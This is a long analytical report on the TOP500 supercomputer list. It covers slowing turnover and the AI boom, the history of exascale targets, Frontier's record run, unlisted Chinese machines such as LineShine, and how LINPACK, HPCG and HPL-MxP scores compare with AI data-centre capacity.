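Turnover on the TOP500 list has slowed. The last-placed machine in June 2014 had ranked 384th six months earlier, so roughly 116 systems had dropped off the list, which would mean an average stay of 2.2 years at that rate. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* reported a fall from 400th to 500th place on the November 2019 list, which implies about 100 departures and a stay of 2.5 years. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* found an average of 48 new systems per list over about two years, equivalent to a stay of 5.2 years. The 27 new systems of November 2026 would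 imply 9.3 years if that rate lasted. Performance thresholds nevertheless continued to rise in the lower ranks, according to TOP500 (2026). The threshold for the top 50 rose by 12% in five months.

Longer stays on the list are easy to document, but they are partly a result of slower improvement in chips. When a new machine uses only slightly less electricity for the same work, its owner has less reason to replace the old one. And ageing reduces growth only while the average age is rising. Once that age settles, performance on the list grows at the same rate as the performance of new machines, with a lag of a few years.

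With steady turnover, a machine's average age is half its average stay, so the lengthening of the average stay from 2.2 to 5.2 years would have raised the average age by roughly 1.5 years. At the list's old growth rate of 87% a year, a delay of that length would make its combined speed about 2.6 times lower. The combined speed is actually about fifty times below its old trend, so longer stays alone explain only a small part of the gap. They probably matter more at 500th place, where the score depends directly on how many newcomers push older machines out.

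*The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested in 2019 that universities, companies and smaller countries were postponing purchases until they saw how the first exascale designs performed. If so, turnover in the Top500 should have recovered after Frontier's debut in 2022. It recovered briefly near the top of the list, where 9 of the first 25 machines were new in November 2023, according to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023). Only 8% of the other 475 were new. Waiting for exascale may have delayed some purchases, but it can't account for the low turnover since then.

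The same article criticized Chinese internet companies and their suppliers for filling the list by running LINPACK on many separate sections of their clusters. China had 227 systems on that list and 212 a year later, when TOP500 reported the fewest new entries since the project began. These submissions may have kept turnover and the score needed to enter the list artificially high until about 2019. Their decline would help explain why growth in the 500th system's speed slowed a second time while growth in the list's total speed did not. The dates fit this explanation, but other changes in those years could have had the same effect.

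### The AI boom came too late to start the slowdown

Many observers linked November 2026's record low in new systems to AI. Shilov (2026) wrote that AI data centres were taking up new hardware. According to 翁, citing a report by the American site Network World, the organisers believe that growth has moved to "AI factories" and from capability systems to capacity systems. A capability system is designed to run one very large calculation, and a capacity system to run many smaller jobs for many users.

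AI can't have caused the original slowdown. The AI building boom took off after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more than nine years after growth slowed in the list's combined speed and 14 years after it slowed for the 500th-ranked system. The Next Platform reported in July 2015 that growth over the previous two years was at an all-time low and that systems were being replaced far more slowly than usual. The earlier record low in new entries, in November 2020, also came before the boom.

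AI buyers could still have worsened the slowdown. They compete with laboratories for the same accelerators, memory and electricity, and chip makers have started to sacrifice 64-bit speed for the lower precisions that AI uses. This competition could plausibly explain the latest fall in the number of newcomers. But the combined speed of the list has kept growing by about 40% a year, much as it did before the AI boom. If AI companies were causing a serious shortage of hardware for public supercomputing, that rate should have dropped by now. The entry score has grown by only about 14% a year since November 2020, but its growth had already slowed to 16% in the year before that. So far, the only evidence of an AI effect is the lower turnover and, less certainly, the weak growth at the very top of the list since 2022.

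AI has also brought hardware onto the list. Of the 45 new machines in November 2025, 21 combined Intel processors with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 accelerators, the chips that AI companies buy. Those 21 machines supplied 47% of the new theoretical peak speed. Without the AI market, Nvidia and AMD would have had far less money to develop accelerators, and public laboratories might have had slower machines.

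### The next public machines

The US Department of Energy is paying for nine new systems at its Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos laboratories over the next few years, according to *Modest HPC Centers*. They will use Nvidia and AMD chips. Lux, which entered the November 2026 list at No. 14, is the first of two AMD machines in a $1 billion agreement with the department, as Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. When the department announced the agreement in 2025, Oak Ridge expected the second machine, Discovery, to arrive in 2028.

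Europe's next exascale machine is Alice Recoque, in France. A DatacenterDynamics article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025) names AMD and the French company Eviden as its suppliers. Its European sponsors have promised more than one exaflop on LINPACK, which would put it near Aurora and JUPITER and well behind LineShine. The Japanese research institute RIKEN is developing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia, and in 2025 gave a target date of around 2030. RIKEN hopes to run applications up to 100 times as fast as on Fugaku, but part of that gain would come from better algorithms and lower precision, so it does not translate into a LINPACK score.

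For top performance to keep doubling every two years, as it has since Titan, the leading machine would need to reach about 4.4 exaflops by mid-2028. That machine would draw 72 megawatts at El Capitan's efficiency, or 60 at KAIROS's higher efficiency, compared with the 42 that LineShine draws.

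## What did crossing the exascale threshold in 2022 show?

The goal of running an exascale machine on about 20 megawatts goes back to 2007, when no listed computer had yet reached one petaflop. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, to lead a study of whether engineers could build an exascale machine, a thousand times faster than a petaflop one, by 2015. DARPA issued the study on 28 September 2008, according to *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* (Scientific Computing), and *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints it.

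The Cray 2 reached a gigaflop in 1985, ASCI Red a teraflop in 1997 and Roadrunner a petaflop in 2008, so each thousandfold step took eleven or twelve years. DARPA hoped to reach an exaflop about seven years after Roadrunner's petaflop, but it took fourteen.

### The four obstacles

Kogge's group assumed that nobody would accept a machine as exascale unless it exceeded 10^18 flop/s on LINPACK, but it wanted the machine to do much more than that. About 10 petabytes of memory would be enough to run LINPACK and a few other problems, while a machine for general use would need 100 petabytes. The group mostly left cost out of its calculations.

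It named four obstacles, and energy was the worst. At one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, an exaflop machine uses 10^18 × 10^-12 = 10^6 joules per second, or one megawatt. A limit of 20 megawatts therefore allows 20 picojoules per operation, or 50 gigaflops per watt. Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, recalls that the arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 picojoules at the time, which engineers could expect to reduce to between 5 and 10. But moving numbers between chips, boards and racks takes far more energy than computing with them. In total, a conventional design for 2015 would have needed at least 1,000 picojoules per operation, or a gigawatt for one exaflop, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

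The second obstacle was memory, because no available technology could store enough data and deliver it fast enough within the power limit. The third was concurrency, the number of operations a machine must perform at once. With clock rates stuck near a billion cycles per second, 10^18 operations per second would require about a billion in every cycle, and programmers would have to divide their problems accordingly. The last was resilience, the ability to keep working when parts fail. An exascale machine would have so many parts that it would stop every 24 minutes on average, or every four hours if manufacturers made the parts ten times as reliable.

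Bill Dally, then at Stanford University, worked out a design from scratch for the group. Each chip would have 742 cores, with four arithmetic units per core, and run at 1.5 billion cycles per second, for about 4.5 teraflops per chip. With 384 chips in a rack, 583 racks would reach one exaflop. The machine would have had about 166 million cores and drawn 67 megawatts, though a later study estimated nearer 500 megawatts. The group concluded that an exaflop machine could not be built by 2015, and Kogge added in 2011 that a practical one might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

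### How the date slipped

The US Department of Energy took up the goal with a later date. The workshop behind its *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* aimed in December 2009 for exascale computers by 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from about the same time, lists the conditions as delivery in 2018, power use below 20 megawatts and a price under $200 million. By 2014 the target was 2020, according to Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia. *On the impact of quantum computing technology on future developments* (2017) describes a US plan for two machines by 2023. *Exa-Dune* (2019) gives the expected dates for the first systems as 2020 in China, 2021 in the United States and 2023 in Europe.

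In 2008 exascale was forecast to be seven years away, and in 2014 it was still forecast to be six years away. The forecasts became more reliable after that, probably because they were becoming delivery schedules. The Department of Energy signed the contract for Frontier in May 2019.

The best forecast came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) judged that a machine with a theoretical peak of one exaflop could likely be built within 6 to 10 years and run on no more than 20 megawatts, but that it would have too little memory for many of the Department of Energy's programs. Frontier arrived nine years later, with power use very close to 20 megawatts and too little memory. JASON also found "no particular threshold requirement" for exascale in the department's national security work and recommended investing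 in better-balanced machines instead of aiming for an exaflop by 2020.

### The Exascale Computing Project

The department went ahead anyway and started the Exascale Computing Project in 2016. The project cost $1.8 billion over seven years, according to its *Foundations to National Progress*. Six national laboratories ran it jointly, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ECP Leadership Team Recognized with Secretary of Energy’s Honor Award* (2025). The money went mainly to scientific programs, shared software and research by manufacturers. Frontier's $600 million purchase price was separate.

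More than $280 million went to six American companies (AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia), which had to cover 40–50% of the research costs themselves. *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025) traces Frontier's network and the design of its AMD nodes to this programme and its predecessors. Kothe directed the project and so has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible. Nobody knows how much later AMD would have developed such chips without the money.

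The project spent less than 5% of its money on AI, although AI was advancing quickly in the project's later years. Kothe calls this an "opportunity missed" in his slides. The project also ended with no formal successor, so the software it produced had no guaranteed long-term funding.

### Frontier's record run

According to Holmen's *Frontier Exascale Architecture* (2024), Frontier has 9,408 nodes. Each has one central processor and four accelerators, for a total of 37,632 accelerators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the pandemic nearly stopped the machine from being built. In May 2021 the factory could not find 150 essential parts anywhere, and the worst shortages were of cheap items such as bolts, gaskets and voltage regulators. The last of the 74 cabinets reached Oak Ridge that October.

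Getting all the parts to work together took another seven months. By 13 May 2022, the deadline for submitting scores to the TOP500, Frontier's best run had reached 614 petaflops, enough for first place but well short of an exaflop. The engineers noticed that the power draw rose and fell sharply every four minutes and traced the pattern to a debugging option in a software library. The option made the receiving processor search one by one through a list of all possible senders whenever a message arrived. With it off, Frontier reached 939.8 petaflops on 26 May, so the setting had cut its speed by about a third.

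The machine then crashed in run after run through the night. Early on 27 May it completed one at 1.102 exaflops. The deadline had passed two weeks earlier, but the score was still included in the list published on 30 May.

### Which obstacles did Frontier overcome?

*Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) compares the finished machine with the 2008 study. Most figures in the table come from this paper.

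| Obstacle | 2008 study | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Limit of 20 megawatts per exaflop; designs needed 68 to 155 | 19.1 megawatts per exaflop |
| Memory | About 100 petabytes for general use | About 10 petabytes |
| Concurrency | About 1 billion operations at once | About 530 million threads, each doing two operations per cycle |
| Resilience | A failure every 24 minutes, or every 4 hours with much better parts | A failure every 4 hours or slightly less often |

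**Energy.** Frontier narrowly met this target. It drew 21.1 megawatts during the record run and achieved 52.2 gigaflops per watt, about 160 times the efficiency of Jaguar, Oak Ridge's leading machine of 2009. Oak Ridge also quotes 30 megawatts and 62 gigaflops per watt for Frontier, which together would imply nearly 1.9 exaflops, far above any LINPACK score the machine has achieved. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives a figure close to that 62, reporting 62.8 gigaflops per watt for a one-cabinet test version.

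Most of the improvement came from GPUs, which Oak Ridge adopted partly by accident. It had planned to use a new Intel chip in Titan, the successor to Jaguar, and turned to GPUs when Intel cancelled the chip. Kogge's group had noticed GPUs but not treated them as a serious option.

The 20-megawatt limit was partly a convention. In 2008 people commonly assumed a supercomputer would cost $100 million and last five years. The Department of Energy's rule of thumb was that one megawatt costs $1 million a year, so 20 megawatts of electricity over five years would cost as much as the machine. Frontier cost six times as much as that assumed machine, so by the same reasoning it could have used 120 megawatts.

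**Memory.** The 2008 study had called for roughly a thousand times the memory and storage of the first petaflop machines, but prices had not fallen anywhere near that much. Memory and storage already made up at least 40% of Frontier's cost. The department therefore changed the goal, asking for a machine that would run real programs 50 times as fast as its existing 20-petaflop systems. Atchley and colleagues argue that Frontier meets "the spirit" of the original definition on this basis.

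Frontier, the first exascale machine, is slower than Fugaku, the machine it replaced at the top of the TOP500 list, on calculations limited mostly by data movement. On HPCG, a benchmark for this type of calculation, Frontier scores 14.05 petaflops and Fugaku 16.00, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

Oak Ridge's exascale machine has 37,632 accelerators, each with 220 processing blocks that handle 64 threads apiece, for a total of about 530 million threads. At two operations per thread per cycle and about a billion cycles per second, it performs just over one exaflop. Oak Ridge had never before split a problem into more than about 100,000 pieces. GPUs made the jump manageable because their hardware and software schedule threads in groups, although programmers still had to reorganise their code to suit the GPUs.

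Atchley and colleagues concede that Frontier "struggles" with resilience. In 2023 it ran for not much more than four hours between failures, and they hoped to reach 8 to 12 hours eventually. The usual protection is to save a copy of the data periodically and restart from it after a failure. Richards and Campbell, summarizing the DARPA studies, called this a "non-starter" at exascale. Frontier's shared flash storage can in theory accept 10 terabytes per second, so saving the 4.9 petabytes of its largest LINPACK problem would take about eight minutes. That would be unworkable if the machine failed every 24 minutes, but it is tolerable with failures every four hours.

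### Was Frontier really first?

The TOP500 called Frontier "the first true exascale machine". Several other systems already had some claim to an exaflop, but most of those claims were based on a different measure.

| System | Year | Exaflops claimed | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2018 | 1.88 | Mostly 16-bit operations in a genomics program |
| Folding@home | 2020 | 2.4 | Estimated combined speed of volunteers' computers |
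| Fugaku | 2020 | 2.0 | Mixed-precision version of LINPACK (now called HPL-MxP) |
| Two Chinese machines | 2021 | Over 1 | LINPACK runs reported but never submitted |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.102 | 64-bit LINPACK |

Oak Ridge announced Summit's result in June 2018, when the machine's LINPACK score was only 122.3 petaflops. The genomics program compared genetic variants across large populations, which needs so little precision that the program could use the fast 16-bit units in Summit's GPUs. It was a better demonstration than Frontier's in that it was a real scientific calculation, unlike LINPACK. But the result is a poor guide to how fast Summit would run a simulation that needs 64-bit arithmetic.

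Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, grew very quickly at the start of the pandemic. Its total speed was the sum of the speeds of machines working on separate small jobs and linked only by the internet. They could not have solved one large system of equations together at anything like that speed, because they would have spent nearly all their time waiting for each other's data.

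Fugaku had a claim to be called exascale because it had passed an exaflop on the mixed-precision benchmark. TOP500 also acknowledged in 2022 that there was "cause" to call it exascale because its theoretical peak was above an exaflop. That peak must refer to lower precision, since Fugaku's 64-bit peak is 537 petaflops. Frontier scored 6.86 exaflops on the mixed-precision benchmark in May 2022, more than three times Fugaku's result.

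The Chinese claim is the only one that could displace Frontier as the first exascale machine under the same definition. Data Center Frontier's *The Exascale Era Begins, as Frontier Breaks Supercomputing Barrier* quotes a New York Times report that some experts believed two systems in China had reached exascale first, but their operators had not submitted results. Frontier was therefore the first machine with an officially listed LINPACK score above one exaflop, but it may have been the third to run LINPACK at that speed.

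### What could scientists do that they couldn't do before?

The exascale threshold of 10^18 operations per second mattered mainly as a goal for organising people and money. It helped to justify a seven-year programme, and about 50 engineers at Oak Ridge worked 16-hour shifts in the spring of 2022 to reach it. Crossing it made little technical difference, since Frontier would have been almost as useful at the 939.8 petaflops it reached the day before.

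Frontier simulated a small nuclear reactor in 78 minutes. The program, ExaSMR, follows neutrons through the reactor core and calculates how the cooling water flows around the fuel. Using 6,400 of Frontier's nodes, it tracked 51.2 billion particles in each of 40 cycles in 2,556 seconds and computed 1,500 time steps of the flow in 2,113 seconds. Atchley and colleagues found that these two parts ran 54 and 99.6 times as fast as on Titan, so the same work would have taken Titan about four days. Titan could have done that once, if the problem fitted in its memory, but an engineer comparing dozens of reactor designs could not have waited four days for each.

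In other fields, reaching a particular speed does make a new kind of work possible, but that speed depends on the problem. A global climate model that represents clouds needs to simulate at least a year per day, because climate studies cover decades. In 2023, the developers of SCREAM, an American model with grid cells about 3 kilometres across, reported that it had reached 1.26 simulated years per day on Frontier. At that rate, simulating thirty years of climate would take 24 days. The work won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for climate modelling, an award for outstanding scientific use of supercomputers. This is still a very expensive way to study the climate, since it takes most of a $600 million machine.

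Tungsten is a leading candidate material for the inner wall of a fusion reactor, which has to withstand intense heat and bombardment by particles. Researchers had hoped to improve it by adding zirconium carbide, but Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, reports simulations showing that helium from the fusion reaction makes the material porous and cancels the benefit. The simulations took four days on Frontier. The program they used, EXAALT, had run 398 times as fast on Frontier as its older version did on Mira, a machine from 2012. If that ratio held for this problem, Mira would have needed more than four years.

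WarpX, a program for designing particle accelerators, ran about 500 times as fast as its predecessor had on the supercomputer Cori. Its users could previously simulate one stage of an accelerator driven by lasers and plasma in full three-dimensional detail, and can now simulate a chain of tens of stages. WarpX won the main Gordon Bell Prize in 2022.

### How much of the speedup came from the hardware?

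These ratios overstate what the new hardware contributed. EXAALT's programmers almost completely rewrote its main routine, which made it about 25 times as fast on a single older GPU before Frontier existed. WarpX's 500-fold gain compares two different programs. On LINPACK, Frontier's first score was 63 times Titan's, and ExaSMR's overall 70-fold gain over Titan is fairly close to that. The larger speedups combine faster machines with several years of programming improvements, some of which would also have sped up the applications on older GPU systems.

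Outside experts checked the results, and 10 of the 11 programs with a speed target reached the required 50-fold gain. The bar for the project was low, since only six had to succeed. In 2011, programs typically used 5 to 10% of a machine's peak speed, and Kogge expected that share to fall so far that a machine with 1,000 times the peak speed would do only 10 to 100 times the useful work. ExaSMR ran 70 times as fast as on Titan, which was about seven times as fast on LINPACK as the leading machine of 2010. Kogge's estimate therefore looks too pessimistic for programs like this one. But the project chose these programs and paid specialists to adapt them for years, and a typical research group has neither the money nor the staff to do the same.

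### Five exascale machines in three countries

Frontier was the only exascale system on the list for two years. Aurora joined it in May 2024 and El Capitan that November. JUPITER in Germany became the first outside the United States in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025). LineShine became the fifth in June 2026. Compared with the schedule in *Exa-Dune*, the United States was one year late and Europe two. China was six years late by the official list, but about one year late if the reports from 2021 are correct.

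The five machines had a combined LINPACK speed of 7.37 exaflops in June 2026, 39% of the total for all 500 systems. The three American machines accounted for 57% of the 7.37 exaflops. El Capitan, the fastest of the three, is used mainly for classified work on the US nuclear weapons stockpile.

Among the exascale machines, Frontier and El Capitan use AMD accelerators, Aurora uses Intel's and JUPITER uses Nvidia's, while LineShine uses only Chinese processors. Reaching exascale evidently did not depend on one company's invention or on the American research programme alone. Such machines are still rare. The sixth machine on the June 2026 list, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, scored 0.57 exaflops, a little over half the speed of JUPITER.

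## Which large machines does the TOP500 miss?

The TOP500 lists five exascale machines, but it includes only those whose owners ran LINPACK and submitted the result. The Associated Press (2026) called these five the world's only publicly verified exascale computers. Chinese researchers have described another machine of about that size in a scientific paper, and journalists reported two more in China in 2021. Most of the large clusters that cloud companies have built for AI are also missing from the list.

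### Why owners stay off the list

Electricity is a very small part of the cost of a LINPACK run. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a problem size of n = 37,647,359 for LineShine's record run, or about 3.56 × 10^22 operations. At 2.198 exaflops, the run takes four and a half hours. At 42.2 megawatts, it uses 190 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

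Preparing for the run can cost much more. Trader (2012), in *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500*, interviewed Bill Kramer, who helped to lead the Blue Waters supercomputer project at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Kramer said that some sites had spent weeks or months trying to get a score instead of doing science. A $600 million machine with a five-year life, such as Frontier, costs about $10 million a month, so a month reserved for tuning would cost over 600 times as much as the electricity for LineShine's run. A laboratory can do much of this work while it tests a new machine for faults, so it stands to lose less than a company with customers waiting for its chips.

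NCSA stayed off the list on principle. It had run LINPACK on Blue Waters because its contract required the test, but kept the score private, so outsiders can't check how close the machine came to first place. Kramer (2012), in *Top problems with the TOP500*, argued that the ranking mostly measures how much a site has spent, and that it encourages centres to spend on arithmetic speed rather than memory and storage. For the same money, Kramer wrote, Blue Waters could have had three to four times its theoretical peak, with GPUs in every node, very little memory and a tiny storage system. That version would almost certainly have topped the list, but many scientists would have struggled to program it. NCSA was still boycotting the list in November 2025, according to The Next Platform.

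Principled objections probably explain few of the absences. Kramer noted that many government and industry sites don't submit their machines and don't announce that decision. Secrecy is an obvious reason for some, although classified work doesn't always prevent a submission. El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons work, and its owner publishes its speed without revealing what it calculates. An agency can't do that if it wants to hide its machine's size or existence.

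Cloud companies also have little business reason to seek a ranking. Most do not compete for one, according to *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Customers who rent AI chips care about the speed of their own programs, which rarely need 64-bit arithmetic.

### The companies that do submit

Three of the ten fastest listed machines nevertheless belong to companies. The energy company Eni owns HPC7 (571.5 petaflops) and HPC6 (477.9 petaflops), and Microsoft owns Eagle (561.2 petaflops). Together they account for 16% of the top ten's combined speed. Oil companies use supercomputers to interpret seismic surveys and model reservoirs. This work is closer to a national laboratory's than to training a chatbot, so a 64-bit score is more relevant to Eni than to most companies. Eagle is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Nvidia H100 accelerators,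 so it is one of the few machines whose LINPACK score can be compared with the capacity of an AI cluster.

Companies have also made some countries look stronger on the TOP500 than they were. Some Chinese internet companies inflated China's count of systems by submitting sections of their clusters separately. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops to make the November 2026 list, so Microsoft could in principle divide Eagle into 196 listed machines, more than the 163 that the United States had on that list.

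TOP500 guidelines exclude machines assembled only to run LINPACK and limit machines at a manufacturer's own sites to 5% of that manufacturer's total listed performance. They set no similar limit for customers. To verify entries, the organisers pick a random sample and ask whoever supplied the information to put them in touch with the site. This check can confirm that a cluster exists, but it would not stop an owner from dividing it into several entries.

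### China's withdrawal

China's Tianhe-2 led the list from June 2013 but depended on American chips. *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020) describes 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, or 80,000 Intel chips in total. TaihuLight, which replaced it in 2016, used 40,960 Chinese Sunway processors with 260 cores each. In Dongarra's comparison, TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops on LINPACK but only 0.371, or 0.4% as much, on HPCG, where data movement limits performance.

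When the United States regained first place in 2018, China was already planning exascale machines. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) quotes an official at the supercomputing centre in Tianjin who promised that Tianhe-3 would be entirely Chinese, "from processors to operating system", and fully operational by 2020. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) describes two other prototypes, one with Sunway processors and the other with processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

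Meanwhile the US government put the organisations behind these machines on the Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting certain goods to them without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* names Sunway's centre in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon among the targets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an April 2021 announcement in which the Commerce Department added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the list and accused them of supporting China's military modernisation.

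The sources disagree about when China stopped submitting. Tom's Hardware says it withheld its fastest systems from around 2021, and The Standard says it stopped submitting in 2023. Both could be right if China withheld its most sensitive machines first and ordinary ones later. According to Tom's Hardware, Jack Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. This account is second-hand, but Dongarra helps run the list and is well placed to know why expected entries did not arrive.

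The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 fell from 227 in November 2019 to 63 in November 2024. TOP500 reported 46 in June 2025, with no new Chinese machines on that list or the one before it. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* gives 30, and Xinhua reported 18 for November 2026, which put China seventh.

These numbers reflect how few new machines China submits and indicate very little about how much computing it has. The 27 new systems on the November 2026 list replaced 27 old ones, at least 12 of which must have been Chinese. China's count fell by 40% in five months, while a Chinese machine held first place and supplied 11% of the list's combined speed.

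### The unlisted exascale machines

Two Chinese machines reportedly reached exascale in 2021, before Frontier. They are OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, which the National University of Defense Technology built. Tom's Hardware reports that both appeared in scientific papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, which is good evidence that they exist and are very large.

The evidence for their LINPACK speeds is weaker. A paper usually gives the number of nodes and the speed of the researchers' own program, and readers can often work out a theoretical peak from these. But the five listed exascale machines achieved 51% to 82% of their peaks on LINPACK, so a machine with a peak somewhat above one exaflop may not reach an exaflop on the test. Without a submitted run, the claim that China was first is plausible but unproved.

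In April 2026, two months before LineShine joined the list, Zhou, Wang and colleagues used two Chinese supercomputers to train an AI model that predicts the forces between atoms (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026). One was LineShine. The other, CNIS, has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator has a 64-bit peak of 32.7 teraflops, for a total of 1.47 exaflops. CNIS would score 0.75 exaflops on LINPACK at Aurora's efficiency and 1.2 at JUPITER's, so it would rank between fourth and sixth in the world. TOP500 (2026) says that China reported no big system other than LineShine in November.

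*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes a smaller Chinese machine, ORISE, with 7,086 nodes and a theoretical peak of 200 petaflops. If that is a 64-bit figure, ORISE would score about 100 petaflops even if it reached only about half its peak, as Aurora does. That is 36 times the speed needed to enter the list. The same paper reports 1.31 exaflops for another system, Tecorigin, with only 512 nodes, but in 16-bit arithmetic. A paper's claim of exaflops is therefore not enough to add a machine to the exascale count.

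### LineShine's design

Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, according to Dongarra. A team led by chief designer Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University developed the machine, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper by some of the machine's users, gives 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. Tom's Hardware gives 20,480 nodes, but the listed core count is exactly 22,680 times the 608 cores in a node. The smaller figure matches the number of nodes that one drug-screening project used.

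The LX2 uses Armv9, a version of the Arm instruction set used in most phones. Because the vector and matrix units are inside its cores, LineShine doesn't have to send data to a separate accelerator. Each chip reaches 60.3 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and draws 690 watts, so the 45,360 chips would use about three-quarters of the machine's power.

Every chip has 32 gigabytes of fast memory inside its package and 256 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory outside it. The fast memory delivers about 4 terabytes, or half a trillion 64-bit numbers, per second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip must perform about 120 operations on each number it fetches. Matrix multiplication can do this, which is why LINPACK runs well even though its table, at 11.3 petabytes, is nearly eight times as large as all the fast memory combined. Many other programs perform too few operations per number to keep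 the chip busy. CerebroSim, which simulates a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, ran at 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes, about 1% of their 64-bit peak. Zhou and colleagues' model reached 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, or 24% of the peak at that precision.

The builders also used their own network, LingQi. Its connections are built into the processor package and can read both kinds of memory directly, so data leaving a node does not need a separate network card. Each node can exchange 1.6 terabits per second. Only one of the four layers of switches uses optical cables, which presumably kept costs down.

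### Who made the chips?

Nobody has publicly documented who made the LX2 or how. Dongarra's report says that its manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* notes that the analysis firm Jon Peddie Research has called it "Huawei's LX2". Tom's Hardware says that the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Huawei was therefore probably involved, but no one has confirmed it.

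Where the chip was made is even less certain. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese company SMIC, using a 7-nanometre-class process, the obvious candidate because export controls block access to both the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the most advanced chip-making machines. That is an argument by elimination, and nobody has published an examination of the chip itself. LineShine is good evidence that Chinese engineers can design a competitive 64-bit processor, but weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can produce and in what quantity, since the whole machine needed only 45,360 processors.

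### Why did China come back?

Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the surprise was China's decision to submit LineShine, not the machine's speed. Officials in Shenzhen have presented LineShine as proof of self-reliance "across the entire stack", according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation thinks China wants to persuade the world that export controls are useless.

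Tom's Hardware suggests that China could risk the publicity because LineShine is made entirely of domestic parts, so Washington has no supplies to cut off. This can't be the whole explanation, because OceanLight also uses Chinese processors and has stayed off the list. The same article mentions reports that LineShine had no public funding, which would make disclosure less risky politically. But the state was involved, since the machine is in a national supercomputing centre that helped to design it. CNIS is also still missing from the list. China seems to have made an exception for one machine, and there is little sign so far that it has resumed regular participation.

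### What the list is good for

The TOP500 gives a lower bound on the speed of the world's fastest machine. The fastest listed machine runs LINPACK at 2.198 exaflops, and an unlisted one could be faster. The list is less reliable on when records were set. If the reports about OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are right, it recorded the first exascale machine about a year late.

The TOP500 is fairly complete for publicly funded science outside China, although NCSA is a known exception. The US Department of Energy submits its largest machines, and every operational supercomputer of the European Union's joint programme, EuroHPC, was on the June 2026 list, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade. The missing Chinese machines hardly affect the long-term trend. Adding three of them at one exaflop each would raise the list's combined speed in November 2026 by 15%, but its average growth since June 2013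 would rise only from 40% to 41% a year.

The TOP500 is a poor census of the world's computing capacity, and it misses much more capacity in AI clusters than in Chinese laboratories. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the largest cloud companies submitted their systems. That may well be true for AI work, but it is harder to say for LINPACK, because the companies have published almost no scores and many of their newest chips give up 64-bit speed for faster low-precision arithmetic.

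## How does a LINPACK score compare with an AI data centre's capacity?

Whether the big cloud companies' systems would outrank LineShine depends on the test. CHIE-4, a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips that belongs to the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, has results on three benchmarks. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on LINPACK, 5.9 times as fast on HPCG and only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. LINPACK mostly measures how fast a machine multiplies 64-bit numbers, HPCG how fast it moves data, and HPL-MxP how fast it multiplies shorter numbers. Builders divide their budgets differently among these abilities, so no single score can rank a simulation machine against an AI cluster. In a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, experts similarly said that LineShine's first place may reflect China's wish to appear self-sufficient more than its standing in AI.

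The table uses TOP500 results from June 2026.

| Machine | LINPACK (exaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of LINPACK | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | HPL-MxP gain over LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 7.92 | 3.6-fold |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 16.7 | 9.6-fold |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 11.4 | 8.4-fold |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.6 | 11.5-fold |
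| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | – | – | 7.92 | 7.9-fold |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 16.00 | 3.6% | 2.0 | 4.5-fold |
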